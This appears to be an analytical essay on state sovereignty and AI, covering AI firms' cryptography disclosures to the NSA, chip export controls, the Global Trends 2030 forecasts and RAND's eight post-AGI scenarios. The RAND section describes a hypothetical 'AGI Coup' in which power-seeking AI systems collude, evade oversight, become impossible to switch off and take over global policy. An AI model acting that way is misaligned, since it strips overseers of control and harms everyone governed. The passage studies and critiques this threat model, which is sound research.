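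The earlier refusal to the Pentagon shows real independence, but of a familiar kind. Companies in liberal states may decline to sell to the government, and either side can take a dispute to court. A company that goes to court treats the state as the higher authority. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026) reports that Anthropic's legal tensions with the Pentagon continued in September while the company expanded its services for other parts of the government.

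### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The episode that began to become public in December 2026 is harder to interpret, because the companies had knowledge that the government wanted. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm, withheld their methods, and said the public faced no immediate threat.

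In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described new attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use. Once the findings concerned cryptography in use, the companies treated them much as a government would treat a secret.

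The US government gave the first public warning on 2 December, when three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American companies had made discoveries affecting some current cryptography. In their joint statement, the three bodies reported no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

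The next day the New York Times reported that weeks earlier the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the request, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, and said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. By 8 December the NSA was disputing the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The companies' statement does not mention a pause. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

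If the reports are right, the government made a request this time, whereas in June it gave an order, and at least some of the researchers may have carried on. That would be a weak sign of shared authority, since officials who can issue an order often prefer to ask first. VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". He does not say who supplied this information, so his account needs some caution, but if it is accurate, the state has more control over AI companies than its published laws suggest.

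It is also uncertain whether the companies knew something the government did not. The NSA's alarm suggests that the findings were new to it, but code-breaking agencies hide what they know. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, before academics published the idea, and the British government kept that secret until 1997. It is safer to conclude that private researchers now work at or beyond the frontier of a field that intelligence agencies once led.

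The Rupture Brief warns that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming restricted to two companies and the officials they consult. This comes closer to Bull's new medievalism than anything else in the record of 2025 and 2026, because two companies and a government jointly decided what billions of people should know about their own security, without a vote in any legislature. Companies also make such choices alone. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 1 September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of ability in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its most powerful features at first. By choosing those testers, OpenAI was deciding who could use a potential weapon, much as governments do when they license weapons exports.

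### Chip export controls and the power of brokers

Companies play a larger part in chip controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but it relies on the sellers to apply the rules. Schneier on Security's *The Semiconductor Industry and Regulatory Compliance* argues that this is not working, because American-made chips have turned up in Russian weapons and China is getting around the controls.

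Companies also influence government rules. In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from selling its H20 model in China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied against the ban, and in July the government reversed it. In August the company agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the weakening of the American consensus on export controls partly to technology executives who had earned as much as they could under the controls and were looking abroad. In its account, the administration's new priority was to export the "American AI technology stack" of chips, data storage and models around the world.

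Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others treat technology actors as power brokers in "When the chips are down" (April 2026). The term suits Nvidia, which gains by standing between a Chinese market that wants its chips and an American government that wants both revenue and an advantage over China. Huang changed a major foreign policy by persuading the people in charge of it, as successful lobbyists have always done, but he still needed a licence and had to pay for it.

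Enthusiasts for this claim tend to skip the comparison with older companies. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *AI as the Next World Order* (2026) asserts that technology companies control strategic assets that sovereign powers once monopolised. But in the early nineteenth century the English East India Company had its own army of some 200,000 men, collected taxes and ruled much of India. Bremmer also mentions the company, and says that such firms, unlike today's, ultimately worked in physical space and through governments. Its physical power made it more like a state than any AI company is. Parliament nevertheless began to regulate it in 1773, and after the Indian rebellion of 1857 the British Crown took over its territories and army. This took 85 years, however, during which the company governed millions of people.

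### Whether dependence is a loss of sovereignty

A government depends on a company if it would be hard to do without that company. It loses sovereignty if the company, or someone else, gains the final say. The two often appear together in writing about technology, but a government can be dependent without losing sovereignty. Many NATO members could not defend themselves without the United States, but they still make their own laws. Under Krasner's four-part account of sovereignty, a state whose ministry rents computing power from a foreign company has given up some control but keeps its legal authority and its recognition by other states.

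The risk grows when another government can give the supplier orders. The American companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft control 70 per cent of the European market for rented computing infrastructure, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI backlash is growing — and tech execs know it*. The article draws on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argue that Washington has "weaponised" such interdependence. The CLOUD Act, an American law of 2018, allows US authorities to demand data that American companies store abroad. In June 2026 Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to its best models because of an American decision in which their own governments had no part. In a report from Canada, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*, Rieger (2026) said that the ban had sent shockwaves through the technology industry.

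The authority that Canada or Germany loses in such cases goes mainly to the United States. The loss of independence can be serious, and if it went far enough, their position would resemble that of Eastern European states during the Cold War. This would make the state system more hierarchical, the opposite of the scattered authority Bull described. Countries without a leading AI developer can still resist to some extent. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) observes that they cannot regulate a model where it is developed, but that their markets and rules give them influence over how companies deploy it and what developers have to prove. They have less influence if they cannot do without the product.

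The US government could eventually face the same problem. In June it could switch off two models because the country managed without them for two weeks, and even then federal agencies were among the first users to get Mythos 5 back. If armies, hospitals and tax offices come to run on one company's systems, a government may keep the legal power to shut those systems down but never dare to use it, much as governments in 2008 did not dare to let the largest banks fail. Regulators tightened their control of banks afterwards, but they had central banks and deposit insurance to work with, and AI has no equivalent yet. A company that openly defied a shutdown order and kept operating would be much stronger evidence for Bremmer's original thesis than anything that happened in 2025 or 2026.

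## The US intelligence forecast of a world led by nonstate actors by 2030

*Global Trends 2030: Alternative Worlds*, published by the US National Intelligence Council in December 2012, describes four possible futures, including one in which companies, charities and cities take the lead on the world's problems. It appeared almost nine years before Bremmer wrote of a technopolar moment. The council consists of senior analysts within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies. The council started the Global Trends series in the late 1990s and published a new edition every four or five years, each looking fifteen to twenty years ahead. The 2012 edition was the fifth, and 2030 is now close enough to check much of what it forecast.

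### Megatrends, game-changers and four worlds

*Global Trends 2030* treats four "megatrends" as nearly certain and six "game-changers" as open questions. The megatrends are more power for individuals, the diffusion of power among countries and from countries to networks, demographic change such as ageing and the growth of cities, and rising demand for food, water and energy. The game-changers include whether the world economy will break down or prove resilient, whether governments can adapt fast enough, and what part the United States will play.

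*Global Trends 2030* also lists eight "black swans", single events that would cause large-scale disruption. One is a new respiratory disease that could kill millions of people worldwide within six months. Another is a sudden retreat of American power, which, according to the report, would probably bring "an extended period of global anarchy", in the sense of disorder.

Global Trends 2030 combines the megatrends with different outcomes for the game-changers to produce four worlds. In "Stalled Engines", its most plausible worst case, the United States and Europe turn inward and the risk of war between states rises. In "Fusion", its best case, the United States and China intervene together to stop a conflict in South Asia and then cooperate more widely. In "Gini Out-of-the-Bottle", named after a statistical measure of income inequality, the gap between winners and losers widens, the European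 Union splinters, and borders in Africa and the Middle East break down. The fourth world is "Nonstate World".

The Gini scenario does more damage to existing states than Nonstate World does. Its fictional narrator counts ten new countries in Africa alone, and a Kurdistan made from parts of several existing countries. But by Bull's test, the creation of new countries is not evidence that the state system is breaking down.

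The intelligence council gave no probabilities for these worlds, which Patrick found frustrating in *Through the Glass Darkly*, a review for the Council on Foreign Relations. The intelligence council also wrote that the real future would probably contain elements of all four scenarios, so almost no outcome could count as evidence against the set. A fair test has to rely on its plain statements about 2030 outside the scenarios.

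Before starting work on the 2030 forecast, the council commissioned academics to review the four earlier editions. They found that the series had correctly predicted the direction of change, such as China's rise and Russia's decline, but tended to underestimate its speed. They also complained that earlier editions had described the rise of nonstate actors without making clear how their role compared with that of states. The Nonstate World scenario seems to respond to that complaint.

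### Who leads in Nonstate World

The leaders in this scenario are nongovernmental organisations, multinational companies, universities, wealthy individuals and the governments of very large cities. A transnational elite who studied at the same universities runs many of these organisations. This elite and much of the growing middle class agree that issues such as poverty, the environment, corruption and the rule of law matter, and their agreement across borders gives the nonstate actors public support. Private capital and philanthropy come to matter more than official aid.

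Social media, mobile phones and the analysis of very large data sets let these groups organise without a government's help. Global Trends 2030 forecast that computer memory would become 95 per cent cheaper and that the cost of storing raw data would fall to a hundredth of its 2012 level. According to the report, firms such as Google and Facebook already had more up-to-date information than most governments, and private companies would be able to influence behaviour on as large a scale as states. In the scenario, small militias also have precision weapons that can hit targets a couple of hundred miles away, and individuals can obtain weapons of mass destruction.

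States survive, but governments increasingly see their job as assembling "hybrid" coalitions of states and nonstate actors, with different members for each issue. Small, cohesive countries do better than large, divided ones. Europe thrives because it is used to building coalitions, and the United States benefits because many of the leading organisations started there. China struggles because its government is preoccupied with central control, and Russia finds it hard to work with so many independent groups.

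An invented historian, writing a book on globalisation, narrates much of the scenario. In his account, hackers shut down the electricity grid in several Middle Eastern cities until the authorities release political prisoners. When wheat harvests fail in the United States and Russia, the G20 leaders agree at an emergency summit to reopen trade talks, but farm lobbies block the plan at home, and five years later nothing has happened. Mayors of large cities secure food by leasing farmland nearby and abroad and growing crops in skyscrapers. Some weak governments let outsiders write the laws and set the taxes in special zones.

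In the historian's most revealing story, an amateur biologist's experiments almost release a deadly virus. The public demands protection, many countries tighten their rules, and afterwards "no one is talking about dispensing with the nation-state". Even in the scenario most favourable to nonstate actors, then, a serious threat to people's safety sends them back to their governments, whereas Herz had expected new weapons to turn people away from them.

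Nonstate World would require elites and middle classes in very different countries to keep agreeing on the main problems. National governments would have to keep failing at tasks that cities and private groups could do, and the major powers would have to let them try. Global Trends 2030 acknowledged that opposition from major powers would defeat some of these efforts. Nonstate actors would also have to persuade the public that their power was legitimate.

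The experts the council consulted disagreed about how likely this was. Technologists expected information technology to make states less influential within a couple of decades, while political scientists were sceptical. The report contains a good argument for the sceptics, which is that about 30 companies controlled roughly 90 per cent of internet traffic and governments could use these firms as chokepoints to enforce bans.

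Defense Media Network's *Global Trends 2030* calls Nonstate World arguably the most uncertain of the four scenarios, because nobody has tried such an arrangement and nonstate actors have so far operated in a world where states have the main role. Even if fully realized, the scenario would be a large change but not a collapse, because governments would still make the law and command armies. It is far from Bull's new medievalism.

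### The 2012 forecasts in 2026

The council predicted that no country would be a hegemonic power by 2030, and expected the United States to be "first among equals". So far this looks right. In 2024 the United States accounted for about 26 per cent of world output at market exchange rates, and China for about 17 per cent. Their shares of world military spending were about 37 and 12 per cent. Despite these large leads, the United States cannot dictate to China. In April 2025 it raised its new tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 per cent, and China restricted exports of rare earth metals that American manufacturers need. By mid-May the two governments had agreed to lower most of the tariffs.

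The forecast was fairly safe when the council made it, since China had been the world's second-largest economy since 2010. It is also vague about what hegemony means. The council also wrote that no plausible combination of other powers could match America's military capabilities, and that this would probably remain true for decades. Someone who defines hegemony by military strength could therefore argue that the forecast was wrong from the start. If hegemony has its more usual meaning, the ability to set the rules for others, the forecast is on course but can't be settled until 2030.

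The forecast about China's economy is more precise. The council wrote that China's economy would probably overtake the American one "a few years before 2030". A footnote put the date at 2022 at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in China, and at about 2030 at market exchange rates. On the first measure, China moved ahead between 2014 and 2017, depending on the price survey used. The council had the direction right, but its date for that measure was at least five years too late. Its reviewers had found the same fault in earlier editions.

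The forecast will almost certainly prove wrong at market exchange rates. In 2025 the American economy produced about $31 trillion and the Chinese economy a little under $20 trillion. China's output rose from about half of America's in 2012 to about three quarters in 2021, but by 2025 it had fallen back below two thirds. To draw level in 2030, China's economy would have to grow roughly 9 percentage points a year faster than America's, measured in dollars. China lost ground partly because its growth slowed, as the council expected, and partly because after 2021 prices rose much faster in the United States than in China and the yuan fell against the dollar. The council considered purchasing power parity the better guide to underlying strength. That is reasonable for comparing how much two countries can produce at home, but market rates matter more for what a government can buy or finance abroad.

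The council's boldest prediction was that individuals and small groups would be able to carry out violence on a scale that had been "formerly the monopoly of states". The prediction covered three kinds of weapon, and the evidence differs for each. Precision weapons, one of the three, have clearly spread. From November 2023 the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, attacked more than 100 merchant ships with missiles and drones, and many shipping companies rerouted their vessels around Africa. But the Houthis govern most of Yemen's population and received many of their weapons from Iran, so they resemble an unrecognised state more than a small group.

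Cyberattacks by private groups have caused serious disruption without mass violence. In May 2021 a cyberattack by criminals led the operator of a pipeline that carries nearly half of the fuel used on the American East Coast to close it for five days. The report also warned that by 2030 tens of thousands of people might be able to make and release new pathogens. No private biological attack has killed people on a large scale, but that is weak evidence about how many people could mount one. The deadliest terrorist attack on record is still that of 11 September 2001, eleven years before the report appeared, when hijackers used knives and airliners to kill nearly 3,000 people. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) describes the military capabilities of both states and nonstate actors as improving. The prediction is partly right for organised armed groups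 and still unsettled for individuals.

The council also thought that Western dominance of the United Nations Security Council, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) would "probably" have given way by 2030 to an arrangement closer to the new distribution of economic power. The Security Council has the same five permanent members as in 2012, and governments last enlarged it in 1965, when they added four temporary seats. Changing its membership requires ratification by two thirds of UN members, or 129 of 193, including all five permanent members. In September 2024 governments promised in the Pact for the Future to reform the Security Council, but they did not agree on how, and reform is very unlikely to take effect by 2030. The IMF has changed somewhat more. A reform that took effect in 2016 made China its third-largest shareholder, although the United States kept enough votes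 to block major decisions alone.

Nonstate World has fared worse than these separate forecasts. The clearest trial of its special zones was in Honduras, where a 2013 law let investors run areas with their own rules and courts. Congress repealed the law in 2022, and the Supreme Court struck it down in 2024. By then, the investors in one zone were demanding almost $11 billion in compensation. The pandemic on the list of black swans arrived in 2020 as COVID-19. Governments responded by closing borders, confining people to their homes and borrowing trillions of dollars. Private companies developed several of the best vaccines, often with public money or advance government orders, and governments decided who would get them first.

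### States return in the 2021 edition

The 2017 edition still included a scenario similar to Nonstate World, called "Communities", in which local governments and private actors take over tasks that national governments can no longer manage. In the next edition, the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* (2021), states or groups of states are the main actors in all five scenarios.

The world does fairly well in two of the five scenarios. In "Renaissance of Democracies", the United States and its allies lead a revival of open societies. In "Competitive Coexistence", the United States and China trade heavily while competing for influence and technology, and the risk of a major war is low.

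The other three scenarios are darker, at least at first. In "A World Adrift", governments largely ignore international rules and institutions, the richer democracies suffer from slow growth and political paralysis, and China extends its influence. The order among states breaks down, but no other kind of actor replaces states. Parts of Carney's 2026 speech resemble this scenario.

"Separate Silos" gives states more control. The world splits into economic and security blocs around the United States, China, the EU, Russia and a few regional powers, each trying to supply and defend itself. Governments redirect supply chains and keep information inside separate national or regional internets. In Krasner's terms, the leading powers regain control over what crosses their borders, while weaker countries are caught between the blocs. The scenario is close to the opposite of Nonstate World, which depended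 on networks that crossed borders freely.

The 2021 scenario "Tragedy and Mobilization" begins with a global food catastrophe. The EU and China then lead a worldwide coalition that repairs international institutions and sends aid and energy technology to poorer countries, with nongovernmental organisations in a supporting role. In the 2012 scenario "Nonstate World", by contrast, governments fail to act on a food crisis and mayors find their own solutions.

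The council did not explain why it had dropped the idea, but the rest of the 2021 edition suggests a reason. Nonstate World needed a shared outlook among educated people everywhere. By 2021 the council saw societies dividing over identity and people retreating into groups that shared their beliefs, and it made fragmentation a main theme of the edition. It still expected powerful firms to grow, but thought the most effective states would add to their own capacity by drawing on the expertise of nonstate actors, which the 2012 edition had presented as a rival source of leadership.

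### The end of the series

The next edition was due in 2025. That August the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced a reorganisation that ODNI's *ICYMI* (2025) presented as a return to the agency's core mission. She abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote Global Trends for the council, and withheld the group's finished draft. According to ODNI's *Fact Sheet*, Gabbard's team had found that the draft broke professional standards of analysis to promote a political agenda contrary to "all of the current President's national security priorities". The fact sheet blamed "elements of the Intelligence Community's deep state" but gave no examples from the draft.

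Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Joe Biden, denied that the series had ever pursued a political agenda and called the attack on its staff offensive. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* took his reply from the New York Times. Former officials also told the Times that the draft's treatment of climate change was an obstacle to the Trump administration's support for fossil fuels. In The National Interest's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, the former intelligence officer Paul Pillar called the accusations nonsensical to anyone who knew the earlier editions, which pointed out possible problems without arguing for particular policies.

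Outsiders cannot tell whether the draft was biased without seeing it, but the published editions fit Pillar's description. The 2021 edition treated climate change as one of the main forces that would shape the next twenty years. A successor that did the same would have clashed with the administration's priorities while following the series' usual methods.

Reviving the series would now take more than a decision to resume it. Curlee and Feinberg (2026) report in *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* that Gabbard has since resigned and that the acting director, Bill Pulte, dismissed at least 21 of the council's career staff. ODNI still publishes its annual threat assessment, but it deals mainly with the year ahead.

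## RAND's eight futures after artificial general intelligence

In July 2025, the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation that has advised the American government on defence since the 1940s, published *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes eight possible futures for world politics after somebody builds AGI. In six of them, states remain the main actors and mostly compete over which of them gains. In the other two, states as a group lose power, either to many other actors with AGI of their own or to the AI itself.

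### How RAND built the scenarios

Pavel and colleagues assume that AGI is possible and will transform the world. They began with academic work on AI and geopolitics, found little theory there, and added statements by companies, journalists and technologists. They then drafted scenarios, tested them with 26 AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers, and revised them.

Pavel and colleagues looked for the futures with the largest effects rather than the most probable ones, because even a small chance of disaster can justify preparing for it. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". The warning is fair, but an unfamiliar future may also be improbable, and they give no probabilities to help readers tell the difference.

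The method draws on assumption-based planning, which RAND researchers developed for military use. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar explains that planners start from an existing plan and pick out the assumptions that are essential to its success and easily overturned. They then look for signposts that an assumption is failing, shaping actions that help it hold, and hedging actions that prepare for its failure. Dewar's example is a dinner for two on a restaurant patio. The weather forecast is a signpost, booking the table is a shaping action, and asking to borrow a neighbour's car in case one's own breaks down is a hedging action.

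Pavel and colleagues write a short story about each future and then list what would have to be true for it to happen, because they are not testing a plan. The lists are the most useful part of the report because they show where each story could be wrong. But the report has few signposts, and none as precise as CFG's drivers, so it is hard to tell which of the eight futures is becoming more likely.

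### The grid

One axis of RAND's grid is whether AGI development is centralised, with one actor leading, or spread among many actors in a close race. Pavel and colleagues chose it partly because their interviewees kept raising it and partly because governments can influence it, for example by restricting exports of advanced chips. The other axis is the geopolitical outcome, which they define by who has more power than before AGI.

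| Who gains power | Many actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads": companies in several countries build AGI, but the United States and its allies adopt it fastest and keep the best chips from their rivals. | "The New '90s": the US government and American companies get AGI more than a year before anyone else, and the United States decides who may use it. |
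| US adversaries | "Cold War 2": the United States and China build roughly equal AGI and compete for military advantage and influence. | "Authoritarian Advantage": AGI suits centralised rule, so China extends its influence while unemployment and unrest turn the United States inward. |
| Neither the United States nor its adversaries | "The Wild Frontier": AGI spreads to so many states, companies and other groups that governments cannot cope. | "The AGI Coup": AI systems escape human control, work together and become the dominant power. |
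| Nobody, because AGI development halts | "The Corked Bottle": after a serious AI accident, governments sign a treaty restricting AGI, but the United States and China secretly evade it. | "Mushroom Cloud Computing": China fears falling behind for good and may threaten force against Taiwan, which could start a wider war. |

The categories are loosely defined. In Cold War 2, the United States keeps up with China, and the scenario counts as a gain for adversaries only because the United States used to be ahead. A world in which the United States, China and Russia all declined while India rose would fit the definition of the third row, yet the state system would be intact.

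Neither story in the last row shows AGI development halting. The treaty in The Corked Bottle only slows it, and Mushroom Cloud Computing ends at the brink of war, leaving the fate of AI research open. Pavel and colleagues write that a halted AGI has no impact on geopolitics, yet in Mushroom Cloud Computing the mere expectation of AGI pushes China towards war.

### The Wild Frontier

In The Wild Frontier, governments first lose control of the inputs to AGI. Export controls fail, new manufacturers learn to make advanced chips, and the chips become easy to buy. The models also spread, because developers publish them, people steal them, or building one costs less than expected.

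Many states, companies and private groups soon have AGI, and some have superintelligence. Companies automate jobs quickly to keep up with their competitors, criminals carry out more sophisticated cyberattacks, and hostile states may become more aggressive. The leading developers try to keep their most powerful systems under control, but others take more risks, and people routinely give AGI work that is too complicated for anyone to check. Some systems malfunction and damage critical infrastructure. Governments run short of resources as they deal with all this at once, and they lose power to the other actors.

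Pavel and colleagues mainly assume that AGI is cheap and easy to build, so leading developers cannot stop smaller ones from catching up. They also assume that safety standards weaken as the number of developers grows, and that governments fail to create effective rules. They compare this world with cyberattacks, which many states and private groups can already carry out, and with American fears in the 1960s that many countries would follow China in testing a nuclear bomb. Those fears proved exaggerated, but that doesn't refute the scenario, because cheap AGI would not have the industrial demands that helped keep the bomb rare.

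For The Wild Frontier to happen, attackers must also gain more from AGI than defenders do, an assumption that Pavel and colleagues do not list. AGI also spreads widely in their Multilateral Coalition scenario, but there defence keeps pace with attack, and ordinary organisations use AGI to protect themselves cheaply against cyberattacks. The spread of AGI therefore does not weaken states by itself.

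Even then, an overstretched government is still some way from being replaced. Governments would have AGI too, and the larger ones would have far more computing power than a criminal gang. Frightened citizens might well demand a stronger state, as they do after the near-release of a virus in Nonstate World. The Wild Frontier doesn't describe any company, city or movement taking over taxation, courts or defence. As written, it is a world of many failing states. The state system would collapse only if so many states failed that few functioning governments remained to recognise and support the rest, or if other bodies began to govern in their place.

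Cold War 2 differs from The Wild Frontier in assuming that AGI is expensive. The inputs are still fairly easy to obtain, but data centres, chips and electricity cost so much that only large companies and states can develop AGI. The United States and China take the lead, put AGI into drones, submarines and cyberweapons, and try to make other countries dependent on their systems. Nonstate groups have almost no role. Both powers end up stronger at home and more dangerous to each other.

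A model that cost billions to train can still spread if its developer publishes it or someone steals a copy. The Cold War 2 scenario therefore also requires that the best models stay secret, or that running them takes so much computing power that a small group could do little with a copy.

### The AGI Coup

The AGI Coup scenario begins with a few rich companies racing to build AGI for valuable jobs such as software engineering and chip design. They also use their systems for AI research, which speeds up progress and leads to clearly superhuman AI. Armed forces come to rely on it for critical tasks, and companies and states that hesitate fall behind.

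The companies are in a hurry, so their safeguards are inadequate, and the AI systems have both the inclination and the opportunity to seek power. The systems coordinate with one another while people let them make more and more decisions alone. Eventually the systems become so essential that even people who notice them misbehaving cannot switch them off. A coalition of AGIs becomes the dominant geopolitical actor and largely determines global policy for its own benefit.

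Pavel and colleagues list four assumptions. The first is that capable AI systems can develop goals that conflict with human interests. They cite experiments in which systems learned goals their designers did not intend, and theoretical work suggesting that many kinds of autonomous agent would seek power.

The second is that human oversight and technical safeguards both fail. People tend to defer to automated judgements, especially when they have to decide quickly or cannot easily check the answer. Some developers also plan to use AI to design and supervise more advanced AI, which could pass errors from each generation to the next.

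The third assumption is that AGIs can and will collude. Early research suggests that language models might be able to, but Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that their scenario requires collusion on a much larger scale than anyone has demonstrated. The fourth is that colluding systems could overthrow governments. They find this hard to assess because it depends on what the systems can do and how well states guard key resources. They do not try to describe how a coup would happen, which is an important omission because this is the step at which states would lose power.

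The RAND paper also mentions a gradual alternative, in which people voluntarily hand over one function after another because AGI does the work more efficiently, but calls it highly speculative. In one respect this is easier to believe than the coup, because the systems would not have to collude or defeat anyone. Misaligned systems would still have to avoid alarming people into taking the work back.

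If the AI systems can be controlled, the coup does not happen and some human institution remains in charge. One possible result is The New '90s, named for the decade in which the United States had no equal. It depends on AGI doing what its makers intend, the US government taking direct control of development, rivals remaining more than a year behind, and AGI not undermining the legitimacy of the state. If China led instead, the result might look more like Authoritarian Advantage.

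The grid does not cover the case in which the companies that start the race in The AGI Coup keep control of their systems and do not hand it to a government. A company, or the person who runs it, would then command an obedient superhuman AI. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from RAND's European branch and CFG, considers this possibility and weighs arguments for and against a shift of power to individuals, as well as to AI systems.

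### What the interviewees agreed on

The 26 interviewees commented on an earlier set of five scenarios. In one, AGI under human control led to a new Renaissance, and another was an early version of The Corked Bottle. In the other three, governance failed and power went to AI, to one country or alliance, or to nonstate actors. The interview script called the last of these "Anarchy" and described a "neomedieval" world of weakened states, fragmented societies and informal warfare. The word recalls Bull's new medievalism, a world of overlapping authorities, but RAND's version is mainly one of disorder.

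Nearly all the interviewees ranked China second in AI, and they generally agreed that the United States was ahead. Nearly all also worried that society could not absorb the changes AGI would bring, even if the technology did what its makers wanted. They thought existing regulations and international bodies were badly equipped for AGI and that governing it would require new approaches.

They agreed much less about what those approaches should be. Some wanted a single multilateral project modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Others doubted that rivals would cooperate and wanted the United States and trusted partners to keep a permanent lead. They had mixed views on which policies would increase the American lead over China. Several favoured partnerships between governments and AI developers, but the group disagreed about whether these could include America's rivals.

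Interviewees regularly called centralisation critical, but they did not know how centralised AGI development would be. Many thought a world with few AGI systems would be easier to govern, because fewer untrustworthy people would have one. Others feared that a few powerful states or companies would threaten democracy. Both worries are reasonable, and reducing one danger may increase the other.

RAND's interviewers asked each person which scenario was most likely and why, but Pavel and colleagues do not report the answers. Although the opinions of 26 people would be a poor basis for a probability, they would show whether the experts who helped shape the scenarios found it believable that AI or nonstate actors could defeat states.

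### Weaknesses of the grid

Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that the eight scenarios do not cover every possible future and that each is only as good as its assumptions. They also note that most of the interviewees were AI experts, so technical questions may have crowded out others, and anything the interviewees overlooked may be missing from the scenarios. A historian of state formation such as Spruyt, for example, would probably have asked who collects the taxes in The Wild Frontier. The reliance on AI experts helps explain why the report covers how AI might spread or escape control more fully than how a government loses its authority.

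Pavel and colleagues also admit that the two axes are not independent. Cheaper training, for example, lets more actors develop AGI and makes it harder for the United States to dominate. The UK Government's *Futures Toolkit*, a manual for officials, advises choosing axes from two independent categories of important uncertainties, such as technological and social change. RAND's second axis is the outcome itself. Because Pavel and colleagues included a row in which neither the United States nor its adversaries gain, they had to write a scenario for each of its two cells. The share of scenarios that end badly is therefore no guide to how probable a bad outcome is, as with CFG's scenarios.

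The design also undermines one of the report's main conclusions, that centralisation is "perhaps the most crucial factor" in AGI development. All four outcomes appear in both columns of the grid, so centralisation alone does not determine which one happens. That depends on other assumptions, above all how cheap AGI is, whether anyone can control it, and whether it helps attackers more than defenders. Centralisation may still be important, but the support for that comes from the interviews.

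Pavel and colleagues also measure success by American power. They conclude that investment in American leadership in AI is a foundation for several of the favourable scenarios, but this partly follows from how they defined "favourable". In Mushroom Cloud Computing, a large American lead alarms China, and a shortage of advanced chips makes the alarm worse. The policies that would bring about The New '90s could therefore also bring about a war, and Pavel and colleagues never weigh one possibility against the other.

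The scenarios look different from a European perspective. Negele and colleagues warn that, on present trends, Europe may have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and relative economic and strategic marginalisation. Europe could face that choice in both The New '90s and Cold War 2, although RAND rates the first as a good outcome and the second as a bad one. In either case, European states would lose independence mainly to other states.

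*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a later study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, questions the premise that whoever builds AGI gains power. It argues that success "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A state would have to find valuable tasks for which AGI is worth its cost and turn the results into wealth or military strength, which might not always work. Pavel and colleagues similarly concede that in their first scenario, a country close behind the leader might get most of the benefits. The same doubt applies to The Wild Frontier, because a militia with AGI would still need weapons, money and territory before it could replace a government.

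### How RAND's view changed

Less than two years earlier, some of the same researchers had published a shorter paper, *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), which described four scenarios that differ in who controls AI development. American companies lead in one, and the US government takes over in another. In the third, Chinese organisations make a surprise breakthrough, and in the fourth, governments, companies and universities from many countries work together.

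None of the four scenarios ends with states in general losing power. The 2023 paper warned that AI could become a geopolitical actor with its own motives, and mentioned human extinction, but it expected humanity to "muddle through". By 2025 the idea of AI as an actor had become a scenario, The AGI Coup.

RAND's experts also changed their minds about China. In 2023 their consensus was that China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance, although it might be better at using existing technology. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a freely downloadable model that came close to the best reasoning model OpenAI had released. The people RAND interviewed for the 2025 report described China as a strong competitor with many skilled developers and active state support. Such a quick reversal is a reason not to rely heavily on expert agreement about who will lead.

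The changed view of controls matters more for the state system. In 2023 Pavel and colleagues wrote that AI lacked the chokepoints that help governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons, that computing power was widely available to large and small companies, and that regulation could not contain the technology. In 2025 they listed export controls as a possible lever and treated the cost of chips and data centres as an open question. Their 2023 position, which they had stated as fact, became the central assumption of only one scenario, The Wild Frontier.

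RAND's later work on race dynamics has mostly come from its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, which has also run hundreds of crisis simulations. One of the center's formal models, presented by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, leaves out The Wild Frontier. The model assumes that exactly one of two competing countries develops AGI, and it includes loss of control among the risks of moving too fast. This assumption keeps the mathematics manageable, but the model cannot be used to judge whether nonstate actors might overwhelm governments. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) consider loss of control and rivalry together again in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*. They argue that people can benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful agency alongside it, and that achieving this requires enough stability among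 competing actors.

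## One actor gains lasting dominance through superintelligence

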